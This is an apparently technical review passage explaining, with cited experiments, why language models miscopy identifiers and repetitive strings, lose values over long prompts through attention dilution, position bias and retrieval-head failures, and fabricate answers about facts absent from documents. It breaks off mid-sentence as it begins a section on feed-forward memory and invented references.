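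The rule applies equally to any pair of tokens, so it also works on strings that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where stored phrases cannot help. Their ablations showed that small models depend on these heads to use earlier text. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

The lookup becomes ambiguous when a token has occurred more than once. Suppose the model has to copy "A B A C":

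| Written so far | Candidates if the head matches the last token | Candidates if it matches the last two |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, if the same marker precedes the source and the copy |
| A B | A | A |
| A B A | B, C | C |

In the last row, the first "A" of the copy also counts as an earlier occurrence, and "B" followed it. Matching on one token therefore finds "B" twice and "C" once, and favours "B", the wrong answer. The definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also allows matches on several recent tokens.

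How long a match must be to identify a single place in a string depends on the string. In 3,000 random lowercase letters, a given sequence of four letters hardly ever occurs twice, because there are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ such sequences. In 3,000 random zeros and ones, a given sequence of four digits occurs nearly 190 times on average. In 010101…, a match identifies the place only if it reaches back to the start of the string.

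Models can also copy ordinary words by another route. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that attend to the last token of a word, where earlier layers have assembled its meaning, and copy the word as a whole. After they ablated the heads that copy single tokens, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens but still copied lists of English words. With 32 of the token-copying heads ablated, it paraphrased sentences it should have repeated, and Llama-3-8B turned a short Python loop into a one-line expression with the same effect. Results were similar for OLMo-2-7B and less clear for Pythia-6.9B.

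A UUID has no meaning that could help a model predict it, so the model must copy it token by token. The ablations show that models need these heads to copy meaningless text, but they don't show that a weak lookup caused any particular error.

### Binary strings and repeating lists

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6 Plus to reproduce repetitive strings exactly. Some strings, 128 to 4,095 symbols long, started as a single symbol and grew by writing the string, a random symbol and the string again, so that 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. Others were 95% a's and 5% b's. In a more practical task, the models had to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements into a Python list. The measurements came from simulated oscillations that repeated every two to ten values.

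All the models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%, although every input fit easily within the models' context windows.

Irregular tokenization cannot explain the failures on the binary strings, because Wen and colleagues chose symbols that were each a single token, using "000" and "111" for models whose tokenizers merge digits. However, the models mostly answered without much reasoning, because the team set Gemini's thinking to low and switched it off for DeepSeek and Qwen.

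In a further test on GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen, the researchers varied the repetition directly. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters until the string was 1,000 letters long, then flipped each letter with a probability $p$ between 2% and 30%. A block of length $m$ survives with probability $(1-p)^m$, which for four letters is 92% when $p$ is 2% and 41% when $p$ is 20%. The models copied the string correctly less often when more blocks survived, so random noise made copying easier, as one would expect if the models find their place by matching nearby text.

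Wen and colleagues contrast this matching with copying by position, in which a model writes symbol $k$ by fetching symbol $k$ of the source. They attribute the difficulty of copying by position to the way most current models encode it. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If $R$ is the rotation for one step, the score between a query $q$ at position $i$ and a key $k$ at position $j$ is

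$$(R^{i}q)^{\top}(R^{j}k) = q^{\top}R^{\,j-i}k ,$$

so position enters only through the distance $j-i$. This suits a rule such as "attend three tokens back". In copying, the distance to the right symbol depends on the length of the string. It is about ten tokens for a ten-symbol string and about a thousand for a thousand-symbol one.

The team proves that no one-layer transformer of this type can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. A two-layer one can, because its first layer can work out positions relative to markers around the string. The architecture permits copying by position, but the researchers suspect that training leads models to mix position with matching instead. A small model they trained to copy mixes the two. Some of its attention goes to the markers and some follows local matches, and its last layer gives weight to the right symbol but also, at regular intervals,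 to wrong ones nearby. The researchers could not inspect the internals of the frontier models, so the mixture remains a conjecture for them.

Their remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position. A line break starts a new row. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, the symbol to fetch is always in the row above, a fixed number of columns away, whatever the length of the string. To test this, they trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in position encoding, then gave each the same extra training on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The largest models copied this percentage of test strings exactly:

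| Encoding | a/b strings, 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | Self-repeating strings, 1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 100.0 |

Scores on common-sense questions were about the same (45.9 and 46.8). The comparison is good evidence that position encoding contributes to copying errors, since nothing else differed. Training alone did not fix these errors, as Qwen3-8B, which uses ordinary RoPE, still failed after training on the same task. But the gain varied with model size. A model with 730 million parameters and 2D-RoPE copied only 12.8% of the a/b strings at 4K. The method also depends on line breaks, although a variant, Auto-2D-RoPE, can learn other separators.

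### Three hundred b's

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, gave Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. Some strings were random, some were made up of single-letter runs averaging about 100 letters, and some repeated one letter throughout. The models copied the random strings almost perfectly, but on long runs they sometimes wrote far too much or stopped early. Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's. It also returned 112 empty answers, none for a random string.

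The answer's length of 79,984 characters probably reflects the experiment's limit of 20,000 output tokens more than where the model would have stopped. OpenAI's tokenizer splits a run of b's into groups of four, and if Qwen's does the same, the answer was 19,996 tokens long.

When a model copies a string of identical letters, the only difficulty is stopping at the right length. Guo and colleagues offer a proof that some transformers must fail at this. The problem is similar to that of a counter that keeps only two significant digits. It counts correctly up to 100, but 101 rounds back to 100, so it never goes higher. An attention head also adds up a contribution from each earlier token with limited precision. In a long run of b's the contributions are identical, and eventually one more no longer changes the rounded sum, so the head's output is the same for a longer run. Once this has happened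 in every layer, the logits are the same too. If the model correctly wrote "b" as the last letter of the copy, it must then write "b" again where it should stop.

For a model with $D$ layers and $p$ bits of precision, the proof guarantees this beyond a run of

$$\kappa_D = \sum_{\ell=1}^{D}\left(\bar n_\ell + 2^{p}\right)$$

tokens, where $\bar n_\ell$ is the distance after which the position signal in layer $\ell$ stops changing. Making the model wider does not help.

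The proof covers models with no position encoding and two versions of ALiBi, a method that lowers attention scores with distance. One version computes the penalty by repeated rounded addition, and the other restricts some heads to a short window. The proof does not cover RoPE, so it does not apply to most current models. The guaranteed threshold is also high. With no position encoding, 32 layers and 8 bits, it is 32 × 256 = 8,192 tokens, and with 16 bits it is about two million. A run of 300 b's is only 75 tokens in OpenAI's tokenizer. Saturation could set in earlier, but the proof does not establish that it did in Qwen3.5.

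Experiments with small models suggest that the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters and tested them near that length. With RoPE, average accuracy was 97% on random strings, 81% on strings of blocks and 26% on strings of identical letters. The 26% average hides wide variation between training runs. None of the four other standard position encodings did better on identical letters.

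The team's own design has only two layers and copied every test string up to 2,000 letters. It rotates the value vectors, so what a head copies from the start marker depends on the marker's distance. Four heads record this distance as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Position 300 gives 0, 6, 3 and 1, and position 301 gives 1, 0, 4 and 2. The combination first repeats after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps, and accuracy on random strings collapsed just past that length, which suggests that the model used the remainders. When the researchers applied the same rotations to queries and keys instead, the model predicted all 2,000 identical letters correctly but never predicted the end.

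### What could corrupt an identifier

Tokenizers also cut random letters into irregular pieces, yet the frontier models copied thousands of these letters nearly perfectly, so irregular tokenization alone does not explain a miscopied identifier. A single 36-character UUID should be easier to copy, though Guo and colleagues did not test hexadecimal digits and hyphens. Real tasks are usually harder because the prompt holds many similar identifiers, the output is long, and the model has to choose the right entry before copying it.

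Confusion between similar nearby strings is the cause with the best experimental support, which comes from the repetition tests. Two identifiers can be confused even if they share only a short sequence of characters. In a list of 100 random UUIDs, a given pair of hexadecimal digits occurs in about twelve places, but a given sequence of four has only about a 4% chance of occurring somewhere else. A lookup that relied on only the last two digits copied could jump from one UUID to another and produce a plausible string that does not exist. Such a splice would be recognisable because both halves would be in the prompt.

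The effect of list length is harder to assess. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to write Python code containing a list of decimal numbers, each with 28 digits. The code included every number exactly in 41% of the 2,200 runs with 100 numbers, but in none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500. The output contained none of the listed numbers in 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500.

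A small, constant chance of error per number would not produce this pattern. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, copied every list of 100 perfectly in about 200 runs. At that rate, it should also have copied most lists of 300 correctly. Haque and colleagues suggest that a model loses its place because it has no explicit counter for the numbers it has already written, but they did not test this. A limit on output length could also explain their figures, since the best run of gpt-oss-120b contained 269 numbers when the list had 300 and 271 when it had 500. They mention this possibility but could not check it without the lengths of the raw outputs. Their scoring also counts a number with one wrong digit as missing, so we cannot tell from the results how often models altered a number rather than leaving it out.

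Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, did separate these errors. They had two models extract five fields, such as the date and the company's registration number, from photographs of 3,000 Swedish receipts:

| Type of mistake | GPT-4o | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item, or none | 138 | 4,124 |
| Right item, slightly wrong characters | 403 | 605 |
| Substitute that seems to come from training data | 103 | 129 |

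GPT-4o usually found the right item but got a character or two wrong, while ARIA often left the field empty. These slight errors include misread images, such as an 8 taken for a 3, so we cannot tell from them how often a model garbles a string it received as text.

Text-only errors do occur in deployed agents, programs in which a model uses software tools. Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, gave a travel agent's model lists of flights to present to the user and compared the output with the original data. Depending on the format, 11 to 13% of the table cells were wrong. This figure is higher than the rate of miscopied characters because it includes abbreviated names and missing rows as well as wrong times. The largest tables again caused the most distinctive failures, including output that stopped early without warning. In coding agents, according to *Building Effective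 AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), most errors arise when an editing tool requires the model to quote existing code exactly, because the quotation often differs slightly in spacing or indentation. The paper bases this on engineering experience and gives no measurements.

### Replacing identifiers with short labels

Developers often advise against putting UUIDs in prompts. Bhayani (2026), in *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors*, writes that a model asked for a UUID produces something that only looks like one. He gives no data, and the near-perfect copying of random strings counts against this as a general account. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that Claude hallucinated significantly less in retrieval tasks when UUIDs were replaced with meaningful names or with numbers counted from zero, but it gives no figures either.

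*Using UUIDs in prompts is bad* reports a small test by Hale at Boundary, a company that sells tools for developers. Hale had Claude Haiku group 200 items by their 100 class identifiers and counted misspelled identifiers, dropped identifiers and wrong totals. With UUIDs, the model made 29 errors in one run and 68 in another. With integers, it made 7 and 5. Hale then tried remapping, in which a program replaces each UUID with an integer before the prompt reaches the model and restores the UUIDs in the answer. The errors fell to 5 and 6. Claude Opus 4 was 100% accurate with integers and 80% accurate with UUIDs.

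The remedy works because the model no longer has to copy the long string. Hale counted 24 tokens in a UUID, so the model must make 24 consecutive lookups, all from the right entry. An integer below 1,000 is a single token. The 200 identifiers in the prompt also shrink from about 4,800 tokens to 200, which shortens the distance over which attention must retrieve information.

Remapping uses labels that are shorter, have fewer partial matches with one another and avoid irregular cuts, so its success does not show which of these differences matter. When Hale tested 100 items and 50 identifiers, all three versions made two to four errors. The tokenizer still cut each UUID into the same kind of irregular pieces, so the larger number of identifiers, or the longer prompt and answer, must have contributed to the gap in the main test. The size of that gap is uncertain because it was based on only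 two runs per version. To distinguish length from similarity, one could vary how many digits the identifiers share while keeping their number and length fixed.

The same principle works for other data. Hoang sent the flight data straight from the tool to the user's screen, alongside the model's text, and no cell was wrong because the model never rewrote any. In coding agents, an editing tool can search the file for the closest match to the model's quotation and use the file's text instead.

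A model can still copy the wrong identifier when UUIDs are replaced with short labels, and the error is harder to notice. A UUID with a wrong digit almost certainly matches no record, so the database will reject it. But if the model writes label 17 instead of 71, the program restores a valid UUID for the wrong record.

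## A value lost in a long prompt: what happens to attention over distance

A model can lose a value even if it is only one token long. The prompt states the value, other text follows, and the model then reports a different value from the same prompt. If every value is a single token, irregular token splits cannot explain the error, and if decoding is greedy, neither can random sampling. The fault is probably in how information moves from the prompt to the output. However, "attention fails over long distances" covers several faults with different causes, and in several experiments similar or repetitive text in the prompt did more harm than distance.

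### Two keys and a stretch of filler

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models of two to three billion parameters can retrieve a value from early in a long prompt. The prompt begins with "KEY1 = [apple]", continues with filler, then gives "KEY2 = [banana]" and more filler. It ends with a question about the value of KEY1, followed by "KEY1 = [", so the next token should be "apple". In a harder version, the same key is given three values in turn, and the model has to produce the first. The values come from a set of about 50 one-token words, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. In the main tests, the filler also contained the wrong value 12 more times, at even intervals.

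A model can fail this task in two ways. It may not enter answer mode at all and write, say, a line break instead of one of the 50 words. Or it may write one of the words, but the wrong one. Karim and colleagues distinguish these failures with two margins. If $C$ is the set of candidate words, $V$ the correct one and $z(x)$ the logit of token $x$, then

$$\text{gate margin} = \max_{v\in C} z(v) - \max_{x\notin C} z(x), \qquad \text{value margin} = z(V) - \max_{v\in C,\,v\neq V} z(v).$$

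Three invented sets of logits show how the margins work:

| apple | banana | line break | Gate margin | Value margin | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 8 | +4 | +3 | apple |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | +4 | −3 | banana |
| 9 | 7 | 11 | −2 | +2 | line break |

In the last row, the correct word ranks above every other candidate, but the model still doesn't write it. This happened often in a variant with a single key. With 256 filler tokens, the correct word was the top candidate in 91% of trials, but Qwen2.5-3B wrote it in only 24%.

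On the two-key task, the models differed greatly in how much filler they could tolerate:

| Filler tokens | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-2-2b-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 512 | 0.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 0% | 45.5% | 99.8% |
| 2,048 | – | 0% | – |

Wrong candidates made up 65% of Qwen's errors at 256 tokens and 97% at 1,024. At 1,024 tokens, the average value margin was about −10, which makes the wrong word roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable as the right one.

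The split between the two failures depends heavily on the filler. When Karim and colleagues repeated a single neutral token instead, failures to enter answer mode made up 79% of Qwen's errors at 256 tokens and all of them at 1,024. So the finding that models mostly choose the wrong candidate applies to prompts that keep repeating a wrong candidate.

### Whether the right value reaches the last position

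To find out whether the correct word was still present inside the model, the team trained a linear probe on the vector from which Qwen2.5-3B predicts its answer, then tested it on trials where the model had chosen a wrong candidate. With 256 filler tokens, the probe recovered the correct word in 74% of these trials, compared with about 2% by chance. At a middle layer, it recovered the word in only 8%, so the information must reach the last position late in the network.

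Karim and colleagues describe the value as present but not used. That fits the result at 256 tokens, though the final vector may just encode the right word as the second most likely word. At 512 tokens the probe's accuracy fell to 39%, and on the task with three values it fell to 12%. With longer filler, more of the failures may therefore occur because the value never reaches the final vector.

In another test, the team restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400, so the model can evidently do the task when the assignment is nearby. Whoever inserts the reminders must already know the answer, so they can help diagnose the failure but can't fix it. The reminders also make the correct word both closer and more frequent, and the test can't separate those two effects.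 Karim and colleagues designed controls that restate an irrelevant or a wrong value, but reported results only for the correct one.

Activation patching gives more direct evidence about which part fails. The team paired each failing prompt with a prompt of the same length that used random tokens as filler and that the model answered correctly. They then copied the output of one late attention layer at a time from the correct run into the failing one. The best single layer recovered 18% of the lost margin in Qwen, 23% in Llama and 36% in Gemma.

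The patching results point to attention, spread over several layers, as the source of the error, and give little evidence that feed-forward layers contribute to it. The team concludes that late feed-forward layers also corrupt the answer, because copying in the output of some of these layers from a correct run made the margin worse. But if a feed-forward layer had caused the error, this replacement should have helped. In Qwen's last layer it lowered the margin by 20% of the gap between the runs, so that layer must have supported the right word more strongly in the failing run than in the correct one.

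Distance did much less harm in a more natural version of the task, which used notes instead of keys and models of eight to nine billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 43.5% of the time with no filler and 43.0% with 2,048 tokens of it. Gemma-2-9b-it improved from 33% to 82%, mainly because it stopped declining to answer.

### What "attention collapse" can mean

People use the term "attention collapse" for several different faults. Dilution means that the weight on a relevant token shrinks as attention spreads over more tokens. Position bias means that how well a model uses a fact depends on where the fact appears in the prompt. Representational collapse means that two different prompts produce nearly the same final vector, so the model must answer both alike.

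In research on training, the phrase can mean that attention concentrates on too few tokens and training becomes unstable, which is nearly the opposite of dilution. *Attention Overflow* (Sileo, 2025) describes another failure. When leading models of mid-2024 were asked to suggest items missing from a list, they began to suggest items already on it once the list reached about 100 entries. To avoid this, a model must compare its suggestion with every entry at once.

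*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds two causes related to position. Long distances are rare in training, so models get little practice with them, and the position signal weakens with distance. A wrong answer from a long prompt could come from any of these causes, and each needs a different fix.

### Dilution

Dilution follows from the softmax function that turns attention scores into weights. Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens. One is relevant and has a score of $s+\Delta$, while the other $n-1$ all have a score of $s$. The weight on the relevant token is

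$$w = \frac{e^{s+\Delta}}{e^{s+\Delta} + (n-1)\,e^{s}} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}.$$

With a lead of $\Delta = 5$, the numerator is about 148. The last column shows the lead that the token would need to keep half of the attention:

| Tokens in the prompt | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.5 |
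| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 13.8 |

The required lead is $\ln(n-1)$, which grows by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length, so a model can compensate for a while by making its scores more extreme. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this cannot work indefinitely. A model with fixed parameters and a finite vocabulary can produce scores only within some range, so every attention weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The proof does not establish the length at which this starts to cause errors.

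In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution inside a model. They trained BlockSearch, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and write the four-digit code of the one that answers a query. Positions restart at the beginning of each document, and the query always follows at the same position, so every document is equally far from the query and only the number of competing documents changes.

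| Documents | Relevant document's share of the attention output at layer 19 | Queries for which at least one head ranks it first | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only 36% over this range. The irrelevant documents' combined contribution replaced that of the relevant document at a similar strength, so later layers still received a large vector, but with almost none of the right content. This could help explain why such an error looks as confident as a correct answer. If the irrelevant documents had contributed vectors in random directions, these would largely have cancelled out and left a weak signal. At 5,000 documents, some heads still found the right one more often than the model named it, but later layers receive the heads' combined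 output, not their rankings.

On the same test, the commercial model Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% as the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens). But the larger collection contains more documents that closely resemble the right one. A conventional search system, which scores each document separately and so is unaffected by dilution, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Most of Gemini's decline could therefore come from the search becoming harder.

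The two explanations are easier to separate on HotpotQA, another set of questions. With 10,000 documents, the conventional system still found the right one 79.5% of the time, while BlockSearch found it 0.5% of the time. When Gollapudi and colleagues let only the 256 highest-scoring documents take part in attention from layer 17 onwards, BlockSearch's success rate rose to 78.5%, so nearly all of its loss on this set came from competition within attention.

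A second repair keeps all the documents but multiplies the attention scores by $s\ln n$, where $s$ is a constant that the model learns. The relevant token's advantage becomes $e^{s\Delta\ln n} = n^{s\Delta}$, and its weight is approximately

$$w \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1-s\Delta}},$$

which no longer shrinks with length once $s\Delta$ exceeds 1. This raised BlockSearch to 56.8% on HotpotQA. Both repairs only postpone the decline. On a different kind of search task, accuracy was still falling at 1.7 million tokens even with the two combined.

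Restricting attention also works in general. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that attention limited to the $k$ highest-scoring tokens cannot disperse as the prompt grows. With $k = 256$, a relevant token whose score is 5 higher than the others gets a weight of 0.37 at any length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a softer restriction, which replaces softmax with a function that sets low weights to exactly zero, has the same advantage. Some current models already use sparse attention, including DeepSeek V3.2 according to *CypherTurn* (2026), partly because it takes less computation. But sparse attention also adds a new way to lose a value, because a token it excludes gets no weight.

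### Position in the prompt

In 2023, *Lost in the Middle* made position bias widely known. Models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the start or end of a long prompt, and worse when it was in the middle.

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation. A token can pass information only to itself and to later positions, so an early token has more routes to the last position than a late one. With five tokens and two attention layers, information from the first token can pass through any of the five positions between the layers, which gives it five routes, while the last token has only one. The first token's number of routes grows quickly with more layers. The advantage at the end comes from training, which leads models to favour nearby text because it is usually the most useful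 for predicting the next word.

The argument treats attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they depend on the text. It also doesn't show which tendency is stronger. A model can miss a fact even at the end of a prompt. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. *The Position Curse* (2026) also reports that models have trouble locating the last few items in a list.

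When the task is to give the first of three values, the models' bias toward recent text makes the correct answer less likely. In Gemma-2-2b-it, Karim and colleagues found one head whose ablation raised the correct value's margin over its competitor by 0.51 and another whose ablation lowered it by 0.32. The balance between such heads differs from model to model, which may be one reason Gemma tolerated much more filler than Qwen.

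### Different prompts, the same final vector

Barbero and colleagues also attribute the failure on long strings of ones to representational collapse. They prove that the final vectors for a string and for the same string with its last token repeated once more move closer together as the strings grow. The proof assumes that the influence of position fades with distance.

Rounding then makes close values identical. Suppose a head averages over the whole string, with a value of 1 for each one and 2 for each zero. The average is 1.001 for 1,000 ones and a single zero, and 1.002 for 1,000 ones and two zeros. Many models calculate in a 16-bit format, bf16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Both averages therefore round to 1, and nothing later in the network can recover the difference from this head. The same loss of precision can prevent a model from stopping correctly when it copies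 a long run of one letter.

In Gemma 7B, once two strings of ones that differed by a single digit reached about 50 digits, the difference between their vectors was almost too small for the number format to represent. Strings of varied digits stayed distinct for longer, and adding a comma after every third digit also kept the vectors apart. Ordinary prose seldom repeats one token so many times, so this effect is a poor general explanation of errors in long documents. It matters more for tables, logs and artificial tests.

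In the key-value experiment with 128 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 99.9% of the time when the filler contained the wrong value 12 times, but only 3% of the time when it repeated one neutral token. The misleading words apparently helped, perhaps because they interrupted the repetition, as the commas do. Induction heads could also be responsible, since they would lead the model to continue a long run of the same token. Karim and colleagues did not test either explanation.

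### Retrieval heads

Only a few of a model's attention heads appear to do most of the work of fetching facts from a long prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them with a common test called needle in a haystack. They hid a sentence (the needle) in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. As the model wrote its answer, they counted a head as copying a token if the head put its greatest weight on a token in the needle and the model then wrote that same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copied:

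$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|},$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied. If a head copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle, its score is 0.9.

In models from four families, only 3 to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, the team's threshold for a retrieval head. Fine-tuned versions of a model used largely the same retrieval heads as the original. Like induction heads, retrieval heads copy from the context, but they find the text to copy by its relevance to a question, without needing a repeated passage to match.

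One needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. When Wu and colleagues ablated the strongest retrieval heads, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. When they ablated more of them, the answer was the Golden Gate Bridge, which was fluent and plausible for San Francisco but wasn't in the prompt. Ablating the same number of random heads had much less effect. With 50 retrieval heads removed, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the test fell below 50.

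The effect extends to realistic questions. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct about news articles too recent for its training data, and ablating retrieval heads lowered the quality of its answers by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. Ablation made little difference on benchmarks that the model could answer directly from stored knowledge, but it did more harm when the model reasoned step by step, because the model then had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

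As with other ablations, this dependence does not show that the heads cause the errors of an intact model. Wu and colleagues also report that when an intact model invents an answer, its retrieval heads are partly or wholly inactive. This is partly true by definition, since a head counts as active only if the model writes a token from the needle. Where the heads attended is more informative. During invented answers, they put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, which carries little information. Invented answers can therefore begin in these heads, as can another type of error the paper describes, in which the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage and the model copied something irrelevant.

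In later work, retrieval in BlockSearch also took place in the middle layers, from 11 to 20. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same kind of score to select heads and then optimises them for long prompts.

### Questions that a long document does not answer

Current models are good at finding a single fact. According to *The Position Curse*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, accept about a million tokens. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that commercial models have mostly reached the ceiling on simple recall tests with 512,000 tokens of input, but their scores still vary on harder tests, including MRCR and GraphWalks. According to *TrajLong* (2026), MRCR requires a model to reproduce a particular response from a long conversation with several similar requests, while GraphWalks requires it to trace connections through a long list of links. In MRCR, as in the key-value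 task, the difficulty is telling the right item from its near-duplicates.

Finding a fact is also easier than recognising that it is absent. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested both abilities in 35 open-weight models, using 172 billion tokens in total. A program filled a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then used templates to produce documents from it, so Roig could check every answer automatically. Some questions were about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, or details that a document omits. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model answered anyway.

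The table gives the rate for six of the models, each at its most favourable temperature:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | – |

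At 32,000 tokens the median model fabricated about a quarter of the time. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens the median increase was only about four percentage points, and the rate fell in seven of 26 models. From 128,000 to 200,000 tokens the median increase was six points, with far larger jumps in GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7. Differences between models were greater than the typical effect of length. Roig nonetheless concludes that fabrication rises steeply with length, and stresses that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. Only 11 models ran at that length, and GLM 4.5, the best at both shorter lengths, was not among them.

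Dilution of a relevant token cannot directly explain these fabrications, because the documents contain no relevant token. A longer collection contains more entities that resemble the missing one, and a retrieval head might fetch a detail from one of those. Alternatively, the model may find nothing and answer anyway. Results for GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B suggest the second explanation. The two models were almost equally good at finding facts that the documents contained (91% and 90%), but their fabrication rates were 3% and 50%. Roig attributes such gaps to training. The tests measured only outputs, so they cannot show which part of the model failed.

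Temperature had a small and inconsistent effect. Roig compared settings of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of them, and one of the three higher settings did in the other 53%. If temperature made no difference, each setting would be best about 25% of the time, so the results are slight evidence that zero is better. Roig, however, infers that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

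A clearer disadvantage of low temperature was that models were more likely to repeat themselves endlessly. With 128,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B hit the output limit in 14% of its answers at temperature 0 and in 2% at temperature 1. When each repetition makes the next one more probable, greedy decoding cannot leave the loop, but sampling can break it by occasionally choosing a less likely token.

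### Errors near the end of a long answer

A model's own output also becomes part of its context. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They divided each summary into five equal parts and measured how well the source supported the claims in each part. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores in one test with 7,000-token documents were 0.74, 0.75, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.64, from the first part to the last. The drop at the end was larger in longer summaries, but the length of the source made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar pattern, while Mistral-7B mostly did not.

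Yang and colleagues suspect that attention shifts from the document to the text the model has already written. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, whereas Mistral gave all three about equal attention. This is a correlation in two models, and attention weights alone are poor evidence of what affects an output.

The scoring method may account for part of the drop. It scores each claim by its best match with a single source sentence, so a closing statement that correctly combines several passages can get a low score. Under the same method, scores for human-written summaries of news articles did not decline at the end, but news summaries seldom close with such general statements.

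Splitting the document into chunks, summarising each separately and merging the results worked best, raising the score of the last part from 0.64 to 0.75. AdaCAD, which adjusts the next-token probabilities to give the source document more influence, improved the first four parts but left the last at 0.64. If neglect of the source were the main cause, AdaCAD should have helped most at the end.

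## Invented references: what feed-forward memory supplies when a fact was poorly learned

A model that copies an identifier or looks up a value in a long document has the right answer in its prompt, but a model asked for five papers on graph neural networks, with no web search, has to answer from its weights. It may cite papers that do not exist, or real papers with the wrong details. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) gives an example from the reference list of a published 2025 paper. The cited title is real, but the year is wrong, none of the three listed authors wrote the paper, and one of their names appears to be a garbled version of a well-known researcher's.

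References are useful for studying a model's memory because each one combines several facts that anyone can check: authors, title, year, journal or conference, and usually a DOI (a permanent identifier for the publication). Experiments suggest that models get these facts wrong mainly when the facts appeared too rarely in the training data. There is weaker evidence that particular neurons cause the errors.

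### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues (2021) proposed that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories, with keys that match patterns in the text and values that favour certain next tokens. To find which layers matter for a given fact, Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored one internal vector at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Geva and colleagues (2023) added an account of how the answer reaches the end of the prompt.

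For "Fado is the national music of", recall would go like this:

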